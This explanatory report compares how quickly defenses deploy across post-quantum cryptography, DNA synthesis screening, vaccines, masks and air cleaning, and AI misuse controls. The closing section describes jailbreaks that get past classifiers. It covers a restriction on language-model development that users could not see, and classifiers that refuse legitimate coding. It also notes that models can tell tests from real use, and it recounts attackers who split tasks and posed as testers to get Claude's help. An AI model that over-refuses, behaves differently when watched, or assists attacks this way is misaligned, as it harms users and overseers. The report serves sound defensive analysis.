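Devices also have a problem with firmware, the software built into them. A factory controller typically checks each update with a public key that its manufacturer installed. An attacker who can forge the matching signature can use the update system to install malicious code. The manufacturer can sometimes send a final update, signed the old way, that installs a new key and signature method. It has to do this before attacks become practical, because afterwards the device can't distinguish the manufacturer's update from a forged one.

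Some devices have too little memory for the new method, or have the old one built permanently into a chip. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. In payment systems, cards, terminals and banks' own hardware must also all support the same method. A bank can issue new cards, but it will probably have to keep the old method until shops have replaced their terminals.

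A central defense can partly protect devices that stay in use. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes sending the devices' traffic through a separate tunnel that uses post-quantum encryption. The tunnel protects data between its two ends, but it can't change how a device checks its own updates.

Progress on devices is also hard to measure. Cloudflare can count web connections because they pass through its network, but no single company has a similar view of factory controllers or payment terminals.

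### Official deadlines in December 2026

The main US deadlines come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June 22 executive order, and from rules for national security systems that NSA (2026) summarized in October. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set the UK date in early 2025.

| What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New US national security systems | Able to use post-quantum methods from January 2027 |
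| Older national security systems that cannot use them | Phased out by 2030 |
| Other important federal systems, key agreement | December 31, 2030 |
| Other important federal systems, signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| Federal contractors, under a planned rule | December 31, 2030 |
| UK organizations | 2035 |

The previous US target was 2035. The new federal deadlines, which start in 2030, apply only to systems that the government classes as high-value or high-impact. The order gives agencies an extra year for signatures, which are harder to replace. It sets no deadline for privately owned critical infrastructure, such as most power companies, but directs agencies to help the owners plan.

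NIST's draft timetable from November 2024 would end federal use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. NIST has since called on organizations to move faster, starting with their most critical systems. In December, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's NCSC, told organizations with sensitive data or complex systems to move faster but recommended a "measured approach" for most users, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

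Quantum research had already pushed some companies to replace their encryption sooner. In spring 2026, Google found a much faster quantum method for breaking elliptic curves, and the company Oratomic estimated that a machine with about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a widely used curve. Google set a 2029 deadline for its own systems, and Cloudflare did the same in April. All these schedules assumed that an attacker would need a quantum computer.

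### The published attack on lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM in effect hides a secret in a large set of linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the secret. Both standards build their equations from blocks with a repeating structure to keep the keys small.

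Anthropic's AI found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size n of each block than it would in an exponential-time attack. In a simplified comparison, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises n to the power log₂ n steps only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

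The attack needs vastly more operations than the simplified formula suggests, because the total also depends heavily on the number of blocks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks for greater security. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations but are still far beyond reach.

Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the repeating structure. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the published algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its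 standards.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the transition while making systems easy to change again, and it wants NIST to standardize more methods based on different mathematics. This advice is sensible because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old methods. Owners who replace long-lived devices should therefore check that the new ones can accept another method later.

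### The unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography

On December 2, the NSA advised owners of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. It said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other US agencies also said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." The discoveries that prompted the advisory were separate from the lattice papers, although Otto's early report connected the advisory to those papers.

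Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

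The companies haven't named the affected cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects two informed views. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who says he was briefed, advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the public advisory that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and a larger curve might serve as a stopgap. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because officials mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

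If Valsorda is right about ordinary computers, planners can no longer safely wait for a large quantum computer. Attackers could forge certificates and firmware updates as soon as they could afford the attack, perhaps well before the 2030 and 2031 deadlines. The official assurance suggests that this isn't possible yet, or at least not on a large scale, but outsiders can't verify that.

Secrecy is reasonable here, because publishing the method would help attackers years before most owners could protect themselves. But it leaves those owners unsure how much to spend and what to replace first. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same. This secret may also have to last for years, compared with weeks for PHP2Shell.

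### Which part could speed up within weeks

Deployment of the new key agreement could speed up soonest. The major browsers already support it, and hosting companies could install a newer encryption library on the servers they manage, as they do with urgent patches. A serious effort could noticeably raise the 15% figure for origin servers within weeks, though untested updates might break some sites. It would do much less for the remaining 27% of human traffic, because many of those visitors need a new browser or phone. Networks could refuse them until they upgrade, but few websites would accept losing so many visitors.

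New certificates will take months at best, even on the web, because they depend on Cloudflare's launch and on approval by browser makers. As a temporary fix, many website owners could replace an elliptic-curve certificate with an RSA one in days, because certificate authorities already issue RSA certificates. Prince and Valsorda point to different conclusions about this fix. It would help if the weakness is limited to elliptic curves, but would achieve almost nothing if RSA is just as weak.

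Even determined organizations expect to need until 2027 to replace their encryption. Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for all its products and infrastructure from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the change in their own systems forward by several years and still expect it to take until the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Both companies know what the weaknesses are and have plenty of money and skilled staff, so a hospital or water company is unlikely to be faster.

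Better AI tools could help organizations find old cryptography in their software and write replacements, but the tools can't install new payment terminals in shops or replace a controller while a factory is using it. The most useful step organizations can take within weeks is probably to stop buying terminals and controllers whose cryptography can't be changed.

### Recorded traffic stays exposed

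An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. Upgrading the server later protects only future connections, because the recording already includes the numbers that the browser and server exchanged to agree on their key using the old method.

Suppose a hospital sends medical records over connections that use the old encryption until the end of 2030, and an attack on that encryption becomes practical in 2035. Anyone who recorded the traffic could then read the records sent in the four years after 2026, along with anything they recorded earlier. Upgrading a year sooner would protect the records sent in 2030 but none sent before then. A late upgrade can't protect data an attacker has already copied, whereas a late web filter or patch can still stop the next attack on the same data.

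Forged signatures can't compromise past connections in this way, since an attacker who learns to forge certificates in 2035 can't interfere with a connection from 2026. The industry therefore upgraded key agreement first, while a practical attack still seemed far away. Replacing signatures becomes more urgent as the attack gets closer, because a forged signature can give an intruder control of a live system.

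Hybrid connections offer some protection if one of their two algorithms fails. If the unpublished weaknesses affect X25519, the secrecy of hybrid connections recorded today may depend mainly on ML-KEM, and Anthropic's published attack would have to become far more efficient to threaten ML-KEM. The recordings most at risk are of connections that didn't use ML-KEM, which include nearly all web traffic from before 2024.

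Modern web connections normally use a new key each time, so an attacker with a slow, expensive method has to choose which recorded connections to break. Diplomatic messages are more likely targets than someone's shopping. A fast method would remove that limit, and an attacker could use it on old recordings without touching any system where a defender might notice.

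## DNA synthesis screening, and the defenses needed once a pathogen spreads

A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order before the customer has anything to misuse. If someone gets the material anyway and releases a virus that spreads between people, protection depends on vaccines, masks and clean indoor air, which have to reach people and buildings individually.

AI has made DNA synthesis screening more important. Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Even with good advice, an attacker needs physical material, and for many pathogens the easiest source may be a company that sells DNA.

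### What the companies sell and what they check

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. A customer sends a sequence of these letters to a DNA synthesis company, which builds the chain and ships it in a vial within days. Scientists put the DNA into cells, which use it as instructions for making a protein. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* gives the example of a researcher studying a protein that could help treat a rare neurological disorder. The overwhelming majority of orders are harmless.

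A company that screens its orders compares each ordered DNA sequence with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and several triplets can code for the same protein building block, so different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. The software therefore also translates the order into a protein sequence and compares that, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

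In the second check, the company verifies the customer's identity and institution and assesses whether the stated research is plausible. A match in the database doesn't always lead to a refusal, because vaccine developers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for customer checks and describes cost as a major barrier to wider screening. The amount is small for one gene, but a competitor that skips the checks saves the money and ships sooner.

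The main US list of dangerous organisms and toxins has only 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Official lists don't specify the sequences that make these organisms and toxins dangerous, so someone has to work out which stretches of DNA belong in a screening database. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, built a shared database and moved this work to a separate body in 2025. One correction to a shared database can improve screening at every company that uses it.

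### Who screens, and who doesn't

IGSC members have screened voluntarily since 2009. An often-repeated estimate is that they account for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis market. This share overstates the protection that screening provides, because some companies do not screen at all and an attacker can choose to order from one of them.

A 2024 test suggested that orders could get through even when companies screened them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how Edison, Toner and Esvelt asked 38 companies for disguised DNA related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Thirty-six were willing to supply it, and 12 of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The IGSC called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It said its members had screened both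 the sequence and the customer correctly.

The objection is partly fair. A company may reasonably ship a trusted laboratory something it would refuse a stranger, so the test can't show what a stranger would have received. But it does show how much then depends on the customer check, which an attacker could try to pass by working at a trusted institution or impersonating someone who does.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists four goals that the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio has proposed for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Honest customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily, and an attacker should not be able to tell which companies might let an order through.

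That last goal matters because the coverage figure is a poor measure of protection if attackers know which companies don't screen. Suppose 80% of companies screen, and 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order. A company picked at random would then stop the order 72% of the time, but an attacker who knows of one company that doesn't screen can order from that company and avoid screening every time.

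Reporting flagged orders also matters. Someone who tries three companies at random has a 63% chance that at least one ships the order, but a 98% chance that at least one flags it. An attacker risks almost nothing when a website's filter blocks a request, but a flagged DNA order could lead to a police visit if the company reports it and someone follows up.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, weaken the chokepoint further. No outside company sees the order unless the machine sends it out for screening. Manufacturers can build in this step, but it doesn't cover machines that lack it.

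### Ten months to patch the screening software

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether publicly available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software would miss them. A redesigned protein keeps the original's shape and active parts, so it may still work, but its sequence no longer looks like the one in the screening database.

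Researchers took 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and generated roughly 76,000 redesigned versions, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They then ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening tools. They did all of this on computers without making any of the proteins, so they used other software to estimate which versions were most likely to work.

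Most of the original proteins triggered a warning, but many redesigned versions did not. The before-and-after figures come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The last row comes from Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

| What the figure covers | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| One tool before the update, harmful variants | About 23% |
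| Average across tools after the updates, all variants | 72% |
| Average across tools after the updates, variants judged likelier to work | 97% |

The first two rows can't fairly be read as before and after, because one describes a single weak tool and the other an average. Some tools did much better than 23% from the start. The 97% figure is the most relevant to safety, because a redesigned toxin that doesn't work is harmless, and a tool that flagged every such sequence would give staff too many false alarms. But that figure depends on computer predictions of which proteins work.

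About 3% of the variants likelier to work still got through screening. An attacker could generate many versions, as they could against a web filter, but would find it harder to learn which ones pass because each real order costs money and leaves a record. The attacker would also have to test the versions in a laboratory to find out which ones work.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the project took ten months to develop the test method and the patches and distribute them to synthesis companies. PHP's maintainers needed about a quarter of that time after Calif's report. But the biologists started without a standard way to test screening tools against AI designs, and nobody was known to be using such designs to evade screening. A second round of patching should be much faster with a test ready and an attack under way.

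Few organizations had to act to upgrade the screening. Makers of screening software, including Battelle and RTX BBN Technologies, worked with the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Most of the software makers issued upgrades, and each upgrade applied to every order the tool then screened. Horvitz imagined screening updates arriving in the background, as Windows updates do.

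The team kept the work confidential while it prepared the fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team delayed publication until the protections were in wide use. The Science paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared on October 2, 2025, about two years after the project began. Researchers who want the sensitive data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state who they are and how they plan to use it.

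*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test that used short pieces of the redesigned genes. Two of the four patched tools still worked well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested were not good enough to make a protein that both worked and differed enough to evade the patched software.

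That reassurance may not last, because Wittmann and colleagues expect sequence comparison to become less effective as AI design improves. They say software that screens proteins by function instead of resemblance is not ready for use. A better reference list can't solve this, since a truly new protein may resemble nothing on it. Screening companies would then need information from other orders and from the customer check.

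Patching the screening software also doesn't affect DNA that companies have already shipped. Suppliers that keep their order records can run old orders through the new version, and the police can then investigate any orders it flags. This remedy is weak, but it is better than the one available for stolen encrypted traffic.

Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that attention to software flaws may distract from secret weapons programs run by states. A state can make its own DNA, so no supplier can refuse the order. Screening is more useful against an individual or small group that has to buy materials.

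### Two decades to make screening compulsory for some customers

In 2006, experts recommended screening all synthetic DNA orders, but twenty years later US law still doesn't require every company to do it. The table gives the main steps. The early dates come from EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), and the later ones from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

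| Date | Step | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The IGSC introduces screening rules | Members, voluntarily |
| 2010 | The US health department issues guidance, which it updates in 2023 | Companies, voluntarily |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes a screening framework | Researchers with federal life-science funding |
| May 2025 | An executive order tells agencies to revise or replace the framework | Federal agencies |
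| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues the replacement | Researchers with federal life-science funding |
| October 2027 | The replacement takes full effect | The same researchers |

The replacement came 15 months after the executive order's deadline. It requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test screening tools itself, whereas the old system relied largely on companies' own assurances.

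An institution that violates the rule can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's mistake can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably centralize their DNA purchasing to avoid these penalties, which would make the rule easier to enforce.

The policy tries to restore the chokepoint for benchtop machines by requiring new ones to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but doesn't require them to, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in Science. Like old routers or payment terminals, those machines will remain until their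 owners replace them.

A wider gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy, also worries that an attacker could spread purchases across suppliers so that no single company sees them all. NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a future administration can change the policy.

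Congress could require all US suppliers to screen orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces a June 2026 letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA company leaders in asking for mandatory screening. Companies that already screen have a reason to support a mandate, because they lose sales to those that don't. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, address the gap in coverage. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, wants Congress to merge them early in the session that starts in January 2027 and to allow a year for writing the rules. Even on that schedule, binding rules for all US suppliers wouldn't arrive until 2028, and suppliers would probably get some time to comply.

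The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, with no penalties for ignoring it. The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, counts as progress. The proposal won't bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and companies then usually get a transition period.

US screening rules may spread abroad without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. That seems likely for large exporters. A small supplier that sells only in its own country has no such incentive, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

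In the Microsoft project, a small group patched screening software around the world in ten months because the companies involved already wanted to screen. The law has moved much more slowly. Governments have spent two decades trying to get other companies to screen, and a patch doesn't help with those that have no screening software.

### When the chokepoint no longer matters

Synthesis screening can stop an attacker from getting the first copy of a virus. Once the virus infects people, it multiplies in their bodies and spreads without further DNA orders, so even perfect screening from then on would not slow the outbreak. Screening also cannot prevent natural outbreaks or accidents with a virus that a laboratory grew from a sample, and Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without synthesizing it from scratch.

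Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* draws on a study by the research organization RAND to describe the disadvantages defenders face once a pathogen spreads. The pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. A vial of virus costs far less than billions of vaccine doses, and the attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens. Defenders have more money and can work openly, but these advantages help most before an attack, when there is still time to use them.

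Delays also do more harm in an outbreak than in software. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. One case leads to 3⁶ = 729 new cases in the sixth round, after 30 days. If a defense that would have stopped the spread arrives five days late, the latest round of new cases is three times as large. Leaving a web server vulnerable for five more days usually adds five days of risk at roughly the same level.

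However, endpoint defenses against infection have one large advantage over patches, because a vaccine or mask that reduces transmission also protects people who don't have it. The outbreak shrinks once each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, which in this example means cutting transmission by two-thirds. A vaccine that blocks 90% of transmission would do that with about 74% of people vaccinated. The other 26% would still be vulnerable, but they would be exposed less and less often.

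### COVID-19 vaccines: two days to design, 19 months to reach half of Americans

The fastest large vaccine effort in history was the one against COVID-19. The table follows the vaccine that Moderna, a US company, developed with the US National Institutes of Health, but the last row counts people who had completed their first course of any COVID-19 vaccine.

| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
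|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna and its partners settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| March 16, 2020 | The first volunteer gets a dose | 65 |
| July 27, 2020 | The large final trial begins | 198 |
| December 18, 2020 | The US authorizes the vaccine | 342 |
| Early August 2021 | Half of the US population has completed a first course | About 570 |

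The UK had authorized a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, 2020, 326 days after the genome was published. Both designs took little time because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing vaccines made from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Better AI design could have saved at most two days here, but it could matter a great deal for a less familiar pathogen.

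Testing took most of the first year. Researchers had to enroll tens of thousands of people, vaccinate some of them, and wait until enough had caught COVID-19 to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Governments paid manufacturers to make doses before the results showed whether the vaccine worked, which made the delay after authorization much shorter.

In the US, delivering doses to half the population took another seven and a half months. Israel, which had a small population, an early supply agreement with Pfizer and health insurers with good records of nearly everyone, did it in about three. In most rich countries the main limit was supply at first, and later it was people who didn't want the vaccine or had put off getting it.

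Poor countries waited far longer for vaccines. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses, and in spring 2021 India, a major manufacturer, restricted exports during its own wave of infections. Later shipments often arrived close to their expiry dates, and health services had too few staff and refrigerators to use them quickly. By the end of 2023, three years after the first authorizations, only about a third of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about 70% worldwide.

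In low-income countries as a group, the share of people who ever act (m in the formula for endpoint defenses) was below half, so coverage never reached half and the time to half coverage is undefined. By 2023 most people there had already been infected, which made the vaccine less urgent, and health workers had other diseases to deal with.

The virus also changed. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in late November 2021, and the US authorized a booster matched to its newer forms about nine months later, at the end of August 2022, even though manufacturers already had the factories and a proven design. Fewer than one in five Americans took the updated booster. The original vaccines still protected well against severe illness but no longer did much to stop transmission.

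The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If that had happened in 2020, regulators would have authorized a vaccine on April 20. At the pace of delivery the US later achieved, half of Americans would then have completed a course in early December 2020, roughly 330 days after the virus's genome was published. Even that is optimistic, because manufacturers used the months of testing to build up production, and faster testing would leave them less time to do so.

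### Masks, cleaner air and ultraviolet light

Masks and air cleaning can work against a virus that nobody has identified yet. They remove or inactivate particles regardless of the pathogen inside, so nobody has to sequence the virus or redesign the equipment first. How quickly they can be deployed depends on whether people already have the equipment.

An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of test particles, though air leaks in around a poor fit. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one reduces the particles the wearer inhales by 90%. Each wearer has to put it on, and take it off to eat. Surgical masks are more comfortable but leak much more, and cloth masks filter even less well.

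Air cleaning asks less of the people in the room. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of virus, and ignoring virus that dies or settles,

virus in the air = amount released per hour ÷ (room volume × air changes per hour).

An air change is a volume of clean air equal to the room's own, from outdoors or through a filter. Raising a classroom from two air changes per hour to five, the minimum the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended since 2023, reduces the virus in the air by 60%. Portable filters can supply the extra three within minutes of being plugged in, while a new ventilation system can take months to plan and build.

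Ventilation and filters do much less for two people talking face to face, because one breathes in what the other has just breathed out. They also do nothing at home if only offices and schools have them. Teachers may switch off a noisy filter during lessons.

Far-ultraviolet light could clean air much faster. Ordinary germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers usually aim them at the air near the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet lamps can shine into an occupied room because their shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometers, barely gets past the outer layer of skin and the surface of the eye. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues tested five of these lamps in a room-sized chamber while releasing bacteria into the air. The lamps added the equivalent of 184 air changes per hour to the chamber's existing three. By the formula, 3 ÷ 187, or 1.6%, of the bacteria should remain, and they measured the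 same share.

Few filters could match that without very strong airflow. But the test chamber had no furniture or crowds, and the test measured bacteria in the air, not infections. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation, and researchers have less evidence on the effects of decades of exposure than on those of a few hours. Manufacturers make far fewer of these lamps than ordinary lights.

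| Defense | Who has to act | Time until it works, if already on site | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 mask | Each wearer, every day | Seconds | Meals, poor fit, people who won't wear one |
| Portable filter | Whoever runs the room | Minutes | Close contact, rooms without one |
| Building ventilation | The building's owner | Already running | Close contact, other buildings |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | The building's owner, once | Minutes | Shaded areas, some close contact, other buildings |
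| Stockpiled vaccine | Each person and a health worker | Days to weeks | Pathogens it doesn't match, people who refuse it |

All of this takes far longer if the equipment is not already on site. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings, not counting homes. Even if crews could fit air cleaning in 10,000 of them every day, which would be an extraordinary effort, they would need 600 days, longer than the first COVID-19 vaccines took to reach half the population.

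### What stockpiles and early installation change

Owners can avoid deployment delays by preparing before an outbreak. An air cleaner that a school installed two years before a pandemic is already in place when the pandemic starts, but one ordered in the second week may not arrive for months.

An example with invented numbers shows how much time this can gain. As before, the outbreak starts with one case, and each case leads to three others every five days. Half of transmission happens in public buildings, 60% of those buildings have air-cleaning equipment, and the equipment stops 70% of infections where it is installed, so air cleaning reduces total transmission by 21%. Masks cut the remaining transmission by 40%.

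| Defenses in place from the start | New cases caused by each case | Time until a round has a million new cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 63 days |
| Air cleaning | 2.37 | 80 days |
| Air cleaning and masks | 1.42 | 196 days |

Air cleaning alone delays an outbreak of that size by only 17 days. Adding masks extends the delay to more than four months, long enough for a vaccine that meets the 100-day goal to arrive first. With a further 30% cut in transmission, perhaps from people staying at home when ill, each case would cause slightly fewer than one new case on average. None of these defenses will reach everyone, so it helps that they can be combined.

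The example assumes that people wear masks from the first case. In a real outbreak they would probably start weeks later, after someone had noticed the disease and convinced them it was dangerous. Installed air cleaning works without anyone having to notice the disease first, so its 17 days understate its value, especially against an attack that goes undetected at first.

Stockpiles need upkeep. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The government had distributed tens of millions from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. Disposable masks also expire. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters last much longer, and at an illustrative $30 each, one for each of 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion. That is much less than a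 pandemic would cost, although many people would find the respirators uncomfortable and hard to talk through.

Where respirators are stored also affects how soon people can wear them. Those in a warehouse have to be delivered during the emergency, when trucks and staff may be scarce. If hospitals, power stations and food companies keep respirators on site and fit them to their workers in advance, the workers can wear them the same day. Storing one in every home would be faster for everyone else, but many people would lose theirs or never check that it fits.

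Vaccine stockpiles work only for threats somebody has anticipated. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which makes sense because the virus is known and the vaccine works, though health workers would still have to give the injections. For an unknown virus, governments can prepare factories, raw materials and trial plans, which would shorten the wait for a vaccine but not eliminate it.

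Building owners have less reason to prepare than governments do. They pay for the equipment and electricity, while much of the benefit goes to people whom visitors would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Fewer colds and less wildfire smoke indoors would offset some of the cost in ordinary years, but perhaps not enough for a landlord who doesn't pay the tenants' sick leave. A government could require clean air through building codes instead of leaving the decision to each owner. But codes mostly apply to new buildings and major renovations, so old schools with windows that don't open would be among the last to change unless someone also paid for their filters.

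## AI companies and cloud providers: stopping misuse at the source

An AI company whose model runs only on its own servers, or on a cloud partner's, is in much the same position as a DNA company that screens its orders. Every request passes through machines that the company or its partner controls, so a new rule applies to all users at once. The company gives up this control if it publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run a copy of the model, now called an open-weight model, and the company can't recall the copies.

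### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with several layers of protection (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Other tools search past conversations for patterns of misuse.

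Attackers can reword a request to get past a classifier, as they can with a website's filter. A technique for getting past a classifier is called a jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unlocks something harmless that the classifier blocked as a precaution, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Government and private teams tested Fable 5's protections for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

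To allow for mistakes, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. This mostly affects honest users, because there are so many of them. As a hypothetical example, if one request in 10,000 is an attack and a filter blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of everything else, then out of a million requests it stops 99 attacks and refuses 9,999 legitimate requests.

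A company can change its filters within days or weeks. Fable 5 launched with a restriction, invisible to users, on help with developing advanced language models. A day later, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible. Later that month, the company retrained a classifier in under three weeks to stop a newly reported jailbreak. The new version blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

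The company can also choose who gets a model. Mythos 5, released the same day, uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Adding a customer to such a list takes minutes, but checking the customer first takes longer. Limiting access this way depends on recognizing that a model is dangerous before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

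### Banning attackers

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company detects suspicious activity through its own tools or a partner's tip, investigates what the user was doing, identifies who is responsible if it can, and closes the accounts. Closing an account is quick, so nearly all the delay comes from finding the accounts to close.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gives an idea of how long it takes an AI company to stop misuse. In mid-September, the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and later attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organizations. The attackers had tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded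 in a few cases. They got Claude to help by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company that was testing its defenses.

Ten days is fast for an investigation but slow compared with the attacks. The PaperCut agents broke into 78 organizations in an hour. A ban also can't recover what an attacker has already taken. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who targeted military intelligence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop reports that this attacker copied whole mailboxes from makers of drone parts and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. When security products detected the attacker's malware, AI agents rewrote it to evade them.

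A banned user can open another account or go to another company. Bans are still useful beyond closing accounts, because the investigations behind them can lead to warnings for victims and better filters. A company that only publishes a model's weights doesn't see the attack, so it can't warn the victims.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

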